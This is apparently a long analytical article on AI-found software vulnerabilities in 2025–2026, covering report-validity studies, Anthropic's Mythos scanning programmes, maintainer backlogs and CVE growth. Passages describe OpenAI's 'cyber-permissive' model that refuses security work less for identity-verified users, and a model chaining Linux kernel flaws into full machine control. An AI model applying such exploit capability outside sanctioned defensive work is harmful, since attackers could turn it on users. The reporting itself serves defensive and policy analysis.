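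The share of AI-involved reports that were highly complete rose by 5.41 percentage points per quarter. Among those with a verdict, the share that were valid rose by 4.89 points per quarter, a pace of about 20 points a year. This is the best evidence that the improvement Stenberg noticed was not limited to cURL. But Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line, which can't show whether the change came suddenly in early 2026, as Kroah-Hartman remembered it. They also calculated the trend only for AI-involved reports, so it doesn't show whether these improved faster than other reports.

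The study's figure of 61 per cent is close to cURL's 58 per cent, but it leaves out the many reports that never got a verdict, whereas cURL's team tries to assess every security report. The share of AI-involved reports without a verdict grew from 43 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2026. The valid share of AI-discovered reports could be anywhere from 26 per cent, if every undecided report were wrong, to 88 per cent, if all of them were right.

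In one of the study's examples, from January 2026, someone sent the Browser-use project ten findings from a security tool that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One finding described an attack that would work if an outsider could change the web address from which the program fetched its templates, but no outsider could, because the address was fixed in the source code. According to the report, a "multi-agent review" had already removed 23.1 per cent of the findings as false positives.

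In March, someone using Claude told the encryption project OpenSSL that one of its checks for missing keys was wrong. According to the comment beside it, the code was supposed to stop with an error if either of two inputs was missing, but it did so only if both were. A maintainer traced the mistake to copied code and promised a fix and new tests.

The Browser-use error is typical of rejected AI-discovered reports. Maintainers cited incorrect technical claims 14 percentage points more often when rejecting these reports than when rejecting reports with no known AI use.

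### Which uses of AI go with valid reports

Liu and colleagues next asked whether it matters what the reporter used AI for. They analysed the 68,773 reports with a clear verdict, allowing for differences between projects and periods, and reported the results as odds ratios.

The odds of confirmation are the number of confirmed reports divided by the number rejected. If maintainers confirm 75 reports and reject 25, the odds are 3 to 1. An odds ratio divides the odds for reports with a certain feature by the odds for otherwise similar reports without it. A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. A ratio of 2.25 turns odds of 1 to 1 into 2.25 to 1, which raises the chance of confirmation from 50 to 69 per cent.

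| What the reporter used AI for | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing or testing the bug | 2.25 | 1.16 to 4.38 | 69% |
| Diagnosing the cause | 1.42 | 1.07 to 1.87 | 59% |
| Suggesting a fix | 1.36 | 1.02 to 1.82 | 58% |
| Writing the report | 1.05 | 0.78 to 1.41 | 51% |
| Looking up information | 0.93 | 0.72 to 1.20 | 48% |
| Help with debugging | 0.66 | 0.39 to 1.12 | 40% |

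Only reproduction and diagnosis were statistically significant after a correction for testing many factors at once. Using AI to write the text made no measurable difference, which fits Stenberg's advice that reporters supply a reproducer and write the introduction themselves.

The ratios don't prove that AI made the reports better. Reporters whose AI tried and failed to reproduce a bug may not have filed a report, leaving mostly real bugs in the data. Reporters who test their claims may also be more careful in general. Whatever the cause, evidence of testing helps a maintainer decide what to read first.

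Liu and colleagues could identify only 34 reproducers that someone had explicitly described as AI-generated. Maintainers rejected eight of these (23.53 per cent), compared with 5.14 per cent of the others. The difference is too large to put down to chance, but its size is very uncertain, with an odds ratio of 8.16 and an interval from 3.15 to 18.86.

A bug can be real even if the report's demonstration script, explanation or patch is wrong. Maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes in reports they had confirmed.

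### How much work the reports caused

To estimate maintainers' effort, Liu and colleagues counted the actions maintainers took in their replies during the first 30 days, such as asking for information, running a test or suggesting a fix. An ordinary report led to two actions on average. AI-assisted reports led to 0.46 more than comparable reports from the same project and quarter, mostly because maintainers more often checked the code and tried to reproduce the problem. They also asked these reporters for more information, even though the reports were more complete to begin with.

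AI-discovered reports led to 0.93 fewer actions than comparable reports. Fewer than one in five received a reply from a maintainer. Of the 160 that projects closed within 90 days, 96 never got a clear verdict and 71 had no follow-up comments. Liu and colleagues suspect that maintainers see little reason to investigate a possible bug that no user has run into, especially if nobody is available to answer questions about it.

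That can be reconciled with Stenberg's account of exhausted maintainers. A public bug report about an unlikely fault can go unanswered for months without much harm, but his team feels obliged to assess the same fault if the reporter calls it a security problem. The security label, more than the involvement of AI, probably explains why such reports are such a burden on cURL's maintainers.

The study also measures visible actions rather than hours, so it misses an afternoon that a maintainer spends on a long report before closing it without comment.

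### The researchers' own 53 reports

Liu and colleagues turned their findings into advice for reporters and tried it themselves. They sent projects 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing. Each report named the tested version and the affected component, and gave the smallest input that triggered the fault, the commands to run and the resulting error trace. Before submission, a person reran the reproducer on the latest version, and colleagues checked that the test program hadn't misused the library. The submitters disclosed the use of AI and stayed available for questions.

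Maintainers confirmed 37 of the 53 reports (69.81 per cent), rejected two, and had not decided on the other 14 when the researchers wrote their paper. Of the 39 reports they had decided on, they confirmed 94.87 per cent. One rejected report described a weakness that the maintainers didn't think worth fixing, and the other described a failure that appeared only with error-detection tools switched on.

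Liu and colleagues compare their 69.81 per cent with the 25.51 per cent for AI-discovered reports in their dataset. The comparison overstates the benefit of their advice. Fuzzing produces a failure that a maintainer can observe, but only 4 per cent of the AI-discovered reports came from it. Most came from reading code, which may yield only a suspicion. Reports without a verdict also lower the 25.51 per cent. Among decided reports alone, the figures are 95 per cent for the researchers and 68 per cent for the AI-discovered reports. Their trial does show that people who check AI findings carefully can get nearly all of them right, but doing so means taking on work that would otherwise fall to the maintainers.

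### What a 2025 study found about invalid security reports

Private vulnerability reports are harder to study because outsiders see only those that projects disclose. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,942 disclosed reports from HackerOne, 180 of them from cURL. Projects had accepted 86 per cent of the full set, whereas cURL had confirmed only about 15 per cent of all the reports it received before 2025. Disclosed reports are therefore a poor guide to what projects typically receive, presumably because people prefer to publish successful ones.

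The collection was more useful for testing whether a language model could screen reports. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model, the text of each report and told it to act as an expert reviewer. It judged 82 per cent of the 1,989 reports in a test set correctly. A program that accepted every report would have been right 86 per cent of the time. GPT-5 recognised only 28 per cent of the invalid reports, and a model from DeepSeek recognised 44 per cent.

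Many of the mistakes involved reports of plausible vulnerabilities in something the project's bounty rules didn't cover. Others involved reports that relied on screenshots the model couldn't see. The scores are out of date, because maintainers in 2026 can use much stronger models and let them read the source code and run the reproducer. But a model given only the report still lacks information about what the project promises its users. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, a quarter of the AI-involved reports that maintainers rejected described intended behaviour, and 23 per cent fell outside the project's scope.

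The two studies also define invalid reports differently. Zheng and colleagues told the models to count reports that HackerOne labels "Informative" as invalid. That label means a report contains useful information but requires no security action, so a report of a non-security bug could easily get it. Liu and colleagues would call the same report valid because the bug is real.

Both studies treat the maintainers' decision as the correct answer, but that decision doesn't depend only on the evidence. When Zheng and colleagues compared very similar reports with different outcomes, reporters with high HackerOne reputations tended to do better.

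Maintainers have begun using AI to check reports. Liu and colleagues found AI involved in 0.07 per cent of maintainers' replies in 2024 and 3.40 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Bots wrote about two thirds of these replies, and five projects accounted for most of the 2026 total.

### The Linux Foundation survey and the claim that slop has gone

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, published *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, by Sam Boysel and Anni Lai, on 20 October 2026. The report draws on a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, and the software company Red Hat sponsored it. The invitation, *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, was open to people whether or not they used AI and offered them a discount on a training course or exam. Respondents answered questions about contributions,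 review times, their worries and their projects' rules on AI.

Respondents estimated that 25 per cent of incoming pull requests were slop. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31 per cent. Among maintainers of these large projects, 69 per cent reported a growing number of contributions, compared with 59 per cent of all maintainers, and 64 per cent said reviews now took longer. Burnout was their most common concern, at 63 per cent, just ahead of the quality of contributions at 60 per cent.

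These numbers are less reliable than they look, because they are survey estimates and nobody counted pull requests. Rudra (2026) notes in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that only 111 people estimated the share of slop, and that the organisers recruited respondents through newsletters, social media and partners such as Red Hat. Maintainers who are fed up with slop may have been more likely to take part, and bad submissions are easier to remember than uneventful ones. Even fewer people gave the estimate for large projects, so a six-point difference is weak evidence on its own. It is more believable because the same group also reported faster growth in contributions.

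The survey's main finding also depends on what respondents understood by slop. The Linux Foundation's press release, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, equates slop with low quality. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a blog post by Carter, the foundation's head of research, describes "low-quality, AI-generated submissions". Zorz writes "low quality or AI-generated", which would include good code written with AI. Carter's wording is more likely to reflect what the foundation meant. It is still broader than Stenberg's use of the word, because it would cover a clumsy AI-generated patch for a real bug, and his slop reports described faults that didn't exist.

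A more basic difference is that the survey covered pull requests, while Stenberg was talking about security reports. Zorz cites cURL's experience as a sign that the slop problem can ease, but that experience doesn't show that code contributions are improving. Vanderose found that the number of pull requests flagged as slop began to rise in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026, a month after Stenberg said slop reports had stopped. Projects rarely accepted these pull requests and typically closed them within three days.

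The decline after May may be real, or maintainers may have stopped labelling what they rejected. Most gave no reason, and some of the reasons they did give were only an impression that the work looked AI-generated. Either way, slop nearly disappeared from cURL's security reports while it was still increasing in the code submitted to other projects.

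## AI companies' scanning programmes: flaws found and flaws fixed

Studies of public trackers do not cover the searches that AI companies run, because the companies report their findings to maintainers privately. Anthropic publishes running totals for its search of open-source software. By 2 November 2026 its models had flagged 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. The company had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, about 12 per cent of the reports and under 2 per cent of the candidates. Mozilla, by contrast, put fixes for 271 AI-found flaws into one release of its Firefox browser.

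### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced in April 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model defensively. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering.

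The announcement gave three examples, all patched by then. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

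Anthropic did not make the model generally available, because it had no safeguards strong enough to stop attackers from using it. It gave access to eleven launch partners: the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, because flaws in their systems would expose many other people. Individual open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

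OpenAI took a different approach a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be "cyber-permissive" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*). AI models often refuse security work because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person asking wants to fix it or exploit it. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which dated from February, users could verify their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID and get fewer refusals.

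Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted automated checks to decide who got in, so that its staff would not have to judge each case. A source cited in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) said that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

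### How access has widened

Both companies soon widened access. OpenAI was already offering its next general model, GPT-5.5, through the same programme, and on 7 May it began a limited preview of a more specialised version, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing. For later rounds, Anthropic planned to prioritise infrastructure providers, safety testers and the maintainers of critical open-source software.

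By August, Anthropic's business customers could scan their own code with a newer model, Mythos 5, at the usual rate for the text it processed. TNW (2026) reported that they received findings and suggested fixes but could not use the model for anything else through the scan. This restriction lets a company sell the model's ability to find flaws without also selling its ability to write attacks.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work. Each level includes Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing's members moved to one called Specialized Access. Six months earlier, the previous model had been available to about 50 chosen organisations. Any qualifying security team could now apply to use the newer one, so many more people could send maintainers reports of the same standard.

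### From candidate to fix

Anthropic's search of open-source software is separate from its partners' work on their own systems. Its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) covers findings from November 2025 onwards. The first number is the count of candidates, which *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model has found, before anyone has looked at it.

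Some candidates go first to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends others without this check, which is faster, often because the maintainers have asked for everything it has.

| Step | Findings by 2 November 2026 | Share | Lost or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | | |
| Checked by an outside firm | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates | 31,590 unchecked |
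| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those checked | 367 rejected |
| Reported after a check | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed | 4,147 not reported by this route |
| Reported without a check | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates | |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates | |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports | 1,452 unanswered |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 | 12.4% of reports | 4,458 |

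The biggest drop in the number of findings comes before any maintainer is involved. About 28,400 candidates, three quarters of the total, have reached neither an outside firm nor a maintainer, assuming the checked findings and the directly reported ones don't overlap. Anthropic doesn't have enough people to check them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic's October launch post for OSS-Scanner, gave totals of over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Less than a month later, the dashboard showed nearly 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

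Another 4,147 findings had passed the check but had not led to a report by that route. Some will never need one, because Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if somebody else has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. But Anthropic also acknowledges that it has many confirmed bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

Nearly two thirds of the reports were sent without the outside check, so the maintainers who received them had to do the first triage themselves, as they would with a report from a stranger.

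The next table compares these figures with the first ones, from 22 May. The May candidate count comes from the progress report in which Anthropic introduced the dashboard, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). A message on the oss-security mailing list, archived by Openwall (2026), quotes the other May figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
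| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of reports | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unfixed reports tripled even though the share that had been fixed doubled. Over those 164 days, maintainers fixed about three findings a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November and maintainers had kept fixing at the same pace, clearing the 4,458 unfixed reports would have taken nearly four years.

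In May Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of fixes. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before details become public. Anthropic was probably missing some fixes, since projects sometimes correct a flaw without announcing it. Its reports were also adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

The first explanation is now much weaker, because all 1,596 reports made by 22 May were more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 fixes were for those reports, 967 of the reports, or 61 per cent, would still be open. The true share could be lower, because Anthropic has since struck out some reports as duplicates and may not have counted every fix. It could also be higher, because some of the 629 fixes must have been for later reports.

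Anthropic also wrote in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include bugs already patched, and 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported by then had a fix. Several maintainers had told the company that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

### What Anthropic counts as valid

The 94.2 per cent in the first table measures accuracy, and the confirmation rate could be far lower. The outside firms confirm that a bug is real, but the maintainers may later decide that it isn't a security problem, as cURL's team did with most of its OSS-Scanner findings.

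Duplicates are another problem that the percentage doesn't show. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, an article on the German site KIberblick, reports that by early October Anthropic had sent maintainers just under 5,000 unchecked findings at their request. The November dashboard lists 3,225. Anthropic says it removed many reports from the count because they duplicated its other reports, and some because it had withdrawn them. If the two numbers cover the same reports, roughly a third of what maintainers received directly was redundant or withdrawn, and they had spent time reading it before Anthropic corrected the total.

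Mythos also overrated the severity of many findings. By May the outside firms had checked 1,752 findings that it had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094, or 62 per cent of those checked, as high or critical. Anthropic applied that percentage to all 6,202 findings rated high or critical and predicted nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. The prediction holds only if the unchecked findings are as likely to be serious as the checked ones, and they may be less likely if the firms started with the most promising.

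Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of maintainers in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Among the findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that high. Part of this gap is to be expected, because Anthropic reports the findings with the highest ratings first, and a group chosen that way will include many that Claude rated too high.

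Even so, about half of these were serious by the maintainers' own standards, which is very different from cURL's experience. One of the flaws Anthropic has made public let a stranger become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat without logging in, and another let a remote attacker run code on the FreeBSD operating system. In wolfSSL, Mythos found a way to forge certificates, which would have let an impostor run a convincing copy of a bank's website. cURL's code has been heavily checked and its maintainers are unusually strict about what counts as a vulnerability, so its long list of LOW ratings is a poor guide to what the same models find elsewhere.

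### How Firefox fixed 271 flaws

Mozilla announced on 21 April that Firefox 150, released that week, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. The number was widely reported, and Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) presented it as evidence in the debate over whether Mythos was a real advance or hype.

*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's account of the scanning. The Firefox team had been "working around the clock" since February, using the strongest AI models to find and fix hidden flaws. It first worked with Anthropic to scan the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, a model older than Mythos, which led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. The Mythos scan then led to fixes for twelve times as many. Mozilla described the team's reaction as "vertigo" and wrote that many other teams were now feeling it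 too.

According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, Mozilla believed that an elite researcher could have found every flaw Mythos did. Stenberg similarly observed that AI tools had found new examples of familiar mistakes in cURL. But one team could now learn about more of these flaws at once.

The official security notes for Firefox 150 list just over 40 CVEs and credit only three to Claude. SecurityWeek takes this as a sign that many of the 271 flaws fixed were minor or didn't meet the threshold for a CVE. That may be right, but CVE counts can't confirm or refute it because Mozilla often groups several memory errors under one number. The 271 figure also covers only fixes, so it doesn't show how many findings the team rejected or how many were still waiting.

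Firefox made about 270 fixes in one release, whereas by November Anthropic knew of 629 across the 680 open-source projects on its dashboard, an average of less than one per project.

Firefox is open source, but Mozilla pays people to work on it, controls its releases and had asked for the scan. Its developers knew when the findings were coming and could set other work aside. Anthropic's business customers have the same advantages. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product for scanning a company's own code, users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic said this was faster than open-source patching largely because companies fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

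The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many volunteer-run projects, tried to reduce maintainers' work before sending them findings. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans with Mythos 5 that started from each project's threat model, so that maintainers received only findings their project would consider relevant. Each critical vulnerability came with a separately reviewed patch. The foundation reported few false positives. At cURL, the maintainers had to sort the findings themselves after they arrived.

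### How OSS-Scanner works

Anthropic launched OSS-Scanner on 8 October 2026 to bypass its own review queue. Projects that enrol get free, repeated scans by Anthropic's strongest models and receive the results without waiting for a person at the company or one of the outside firms to review them. Cornelißen writes that AI agents cross-check the findings first.

A core maintainer applies by submitting a pull request to the service's public repository on GitHub. The pull request must contain the address of the project's code, a contact, and a Dockerfile, which gives instructions for installing what the project needs and building it. Anthropic checks by hand that the applicant is a core maintainer. The scan then runs without internet access. Two days after the launch, the repository listed nine projects, including Bitcoin Core, the software installer Homebrew, and NSS, the encryption library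 that Firefox uses. cURL joined about three weeks later.

The selection criteria in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) come largely from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. They favour established projects that many others depend on or that handle untrusted data, so new projects seldom qualify. Anthropic acknowledges that many projects already get more reports than they can handle, and it recommends its scanner only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

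Maintainers can tell the scanner what to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kind of patch they want, according to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Used well, these instructions should prevent some of the errors that annoyed cURL's team, most of which were about what counts as a vulnerability. Follow-up scans look for flaws in new code and for older flaws that earlier scans missed. How often they run depends partly on demand and on how widely people use the project.

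The disclosure rules are more lenient than usual. An unchecked finding has no disclosure deadline, but if Anthropic later confirms it through the ordinary process, a 90-day period may begin when the company notifies the maintainers. A project can pause the reports by changing one line in its entry, or leave the programme by deleting the entry.

Cornelißen notes that the terms require maintainers to keep each report secret until they have fixed the flaw. Yet Stenberg put all 45 of cURL's findings in a public tracker, as cURL's policy for minor flaws requires, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks after the email arrived. He doesn't mention any objection from Anthropic, so the company may not mind, at least for minor flaws.

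To demonstrate the quality of its scanner's findings, Anthropic had professional testers examine 97 from an early version, all rated high or critical, in 48 projects. Of these, 85 were good enough for an ordinary report, 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was wrong. Cornelißen objects that the test left out lower-rated findings, which create most of the tedious triage work.

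Results from two projects help to fill that gap. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL said that 72 of its 74 reports were valid and that five became CVEs. Adding cURL's 45 findings, nearly all rated LOW, brings the total to 119 reports. Of these, 113 (95 per cent) described real faults, but the projects treated only ten (8 per cent) as vulnerabilities. The two projects may define "valid" slightly differently, and wolfSSL could still publish more CVEs.

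Some maintainers are clearly pleased with the reports they get. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Anthropic that early AI reports had been "appalling", but that Anthropic's unreviewed reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them at once. He was speaking for the kind of project the service was built for, since OpenSSL's encryption library is backed by an organisation with employees.

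### Whether defenders gain by searching first

Anthropic argues that defenders should search for flaws first, because the flaws are already in the code and defenders can fix the ones they find before anyone exploits them. It expects other companies to build models as capable as Mythos before long, and some of these models may reach attackers. On this view, a maintainer gains nothing by refusing reports, because the flaws remain for someone else to find. Stenberg gave much the same reasoning when he explained why cURL had asked for the scan.

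Finding a flaw protects users only after maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the new version. Anthropic conceded in May that the period in which AI finds flaws quickly and people patch them slowly "presents new risks". It advised developers to release security fixes faster and users to install them sooner, but neither measure gives volunteer maintainers more time.

In June VulnCheck applied Anthropic's own reasoning to the company's backlog, arguing that if other people's tools can find the same flaws, some of those people, including criminals, may find them while Anthropic's findings wait for review. Garrity later found 18 published cases in which a project had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it, so the search had helped no one and the delay had done no harm.

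If Anthropic sent all its findings at once, it would shift its backlog to the maintainers. Nesbitt (2026), who is building a tool to manage such findings for the open-source security fund Alpha-Omega, argues that flaws have become easy to find but the bottleneck is still the maintainer, who must read, confirm and fix each one.

Cornelißen similarly criticises OSS-Scanner, which he thinks helps the projects that need it least. A widely used library that two people maintain after work isn't in a position to enrol, so its findings stay in the slower queue until a reviewer has time. Projects that do enrol take on checking that Anthropic can't keep up with, under terms that limit the company's liability to $1,000. Because unchecked findings have no deadline, a serious flaw could sit unread among dozens of trivial ones.

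Cornelißen grants that nobody has to join. The objection is stronger when Anthropic sends findings to projects that haven't volunteered, although those findings usually come with an outside check. Both sides can be right about the same reports, as in the case of wolfSSL. Its developers fixed a flaw that could have undermined secure connections on an enormous number of devices, and Ouska vouched for the scanner's accuracy. But according to Stenberg, the project was struggling with an avalanche of vulnerabilities in June.

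The case for searching first is therefore convincing for severe flaws, particularly in projects with paid staff, but weak for the thousands of minor ones. A flaw that is hard to exploit is of little use to an attacker, yet it may take up as much of a maintainer's time as a dangerous one. Anthropic's outside firms already start with the serious findings, while OSS-Scanner sends projects the whole list.

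### Findings that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the models that search for flaws, so a large count of flaws is good publicity for them whether or not anyone has fixed them. After the free credits ran out, Glasswing's members were to pay 25 dollars per million tokens (fragments of words) of input to Mythos Preview and 125 dollars per million tokens of output. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Security* advertises over 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities that the company's researchers found in open-source software.

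Most of the findings behind these counts are still secret. To show that it isn't inventing them, Anthropic publishes a ledger of hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one letter produces a different code. Anthropic computes a hash from the description, severity ratings and reproduction steps of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. It updates the ledger only occasionally, so a hash can appear later than the date beside it. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether the text has changed.

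A hash in Anthropic's ledger proves that the company had written down a particular claim by the time the hash appeared, but not that the claim was correct, since a mistaken report can be hashed too. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had counted 230 CVEs for its findings, but only about 95 of them appeared on its public list. The rest were being held back until their disclosure periods ended or the issuing body published them.

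Garrity found that the published numbers didn't match. Around the start of September, the dashboard showed 421 fixes, but the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed. He also noticed more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones and began to doubt the claimed accuracy, which was then 91.4 per cent. His doubt about accuracy is less well founded, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it only edits the description and has to compute a new hash.

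In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called it "weird" that almost none of the vulnerabilities in the May figures had a patch. He objected to a company withholding the details and asking for trust. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

By May, Glasswing's partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. These figures are hard to check because much of the code is private, so outsiders may never see the flaws or the fixes. The open-source figures are easier to check because each fix ends up in public code, and a maintainer with nothing to sell has decided whether it was needed.

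## Public vulnerability counts and evidence of attacks

The flood that Stenberg described in April is easy to see in the public catalogue, which gained 47,801 CVEs in 2025 and 106,057 in the first eleven months of 2026. Known attacks have also increased, though by most measures more slowly.

### CVE totals for 2025 and 2026

The totals are sums of the monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, which the research group compiles from the CVE programme's own records.

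| Period | CVEs in 2025 | CVEs in 2026 | Ratio | High or critical in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 11,913 | 14,615 | 1.2 | 47% |
| April to June | 11,677 | 20,288 | 1.7 | 49% |
| July to September | 11,535 | 36,930 | 3.2 | 55% |
| October and November | 7,244 | 34,224 | 4.7 | 48% |

Epoch AI writes that the announcement of Mythos on 7 April coincided with a large jump in new CVEs. But in its monthly figures, April's count is slightly below March's, and the steep rise starts in May. November's total of 17,223 was four times January's.

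FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90 per cent range reaching up to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). If the rest of December matches November's daily rate, the year will end with about 124,000 CVEs, above the top of that range.

AI explains little of the rise in the first four months of 2026. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, traced most of it to two organisations that assign CVEs. GitHub's count rose to 4,313 from 785 in the same months of 2025, largely because it was numbering old advisories that had never had a CVE. VulnCheck's rose from 26 to 837. Their combined increase of 4,339 was about the same as the net increase for the whole catalogue. Gamblin put AI-discovered flaws at under 1 per cent of the total, although nobody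 can count the ones whose finders didn't mention AI.

Old paperwork explains the rise in summer and autumn less well. Gamblin told security teams to expect about 6,000 CVEs a month, but November had nearly three times as many. By July the rise had also reached the big vendors. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* counts 2,363 high-severity CVEs that month from twenty large companies and projects, including Microsoft, Oracle and Linux, up from 433 a year earlier. Critical ones rose from 63 to 703. These twenty account for at least half of the increase in serious CVEs between the two months, based on Epoch AI's totals. The timing fits the spread of AI tools, but neither data set records how the flaws were found.

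### The database that stopped describing every CVE

A new CVE often comes with little detail. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added severity scores and lists of affected products to each CVE in its National Vulnerability Database, which many companies use to decide what to patch. On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add these details to every CVE.

NIST (2026) explained that CVE submissions had grown by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. It processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog dating from early 2024. NIST moved the backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used and to flaws in certain kinds of important software. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog,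 will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists some of these kinds, including backup tools, remote-access software and the libraries such programs need to run. Anyone can email NIST to ask for another CVE to be added.

NIST made this decision when the catalogue was growing by fewer than 6,000 entries a month. At its 2025 pace of about 3,500 entries a month, NIST could have processed one in five of the entries added in November.

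### Linux and the large vendors

The number of CVEs per Linux kernel release rose from about 500 to roughly 1,200 with version 7.0, and later to nearly 2,000, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*.

Stenberg's October slides list some vendors' security fixes from spring 2026: 271 in Firefox, a "near-record" 167 at Microsoft, at least 450 at Oracle, at least 52 at Apple (up from 20) and 127 in Chrome (up from 30). The Firefox figure comes from Mozilla's announcement about its Mythos scan. Stenberg gives no source or exact dates for the others, so it isn't clear whether each covers a single update, or what the earlier Apple and Chrome figures refer to. Gamblin's data also show an increase for Chrome, which published 252 CVEs from January to April, compared with 52 a year earlier.

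The same data list 176 CVEs from Mozilla for those four months, fewer than Firefox's 271 fixes. In *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, Wilson (2026) writes that by October some updates contained up to 1,000 fixes, and argues that the number is of little use to defenders unless they know which bugs an attacker could exploit.

### What a CVE count measures

A CVE is a number that an organisation has chosen to assign to a fault, and organisations use different criteria. The Linux kernel's CVE team assigns one to almost any bug fix that might conceivably affect security. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Meissner (2026) quotes an exchange in which another subscriber to the oss-security list asked whether this was "malicious compliance", meaning following a rule so literally that the rule looks foolish. cURL, by contrast, usually refuses a CVE for a fault that only lets a malicious server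 crash the program.

The date of a CVE can also depend on when a reviewer has time to work on it. The Linux kernel team published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours on 19 and 20 July. Kroah-Hartman explained in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026) that he had caught up on a review queue after six weeks of conferences and holidays. These CVEs made up more than 4 per cent of the world's total for July.

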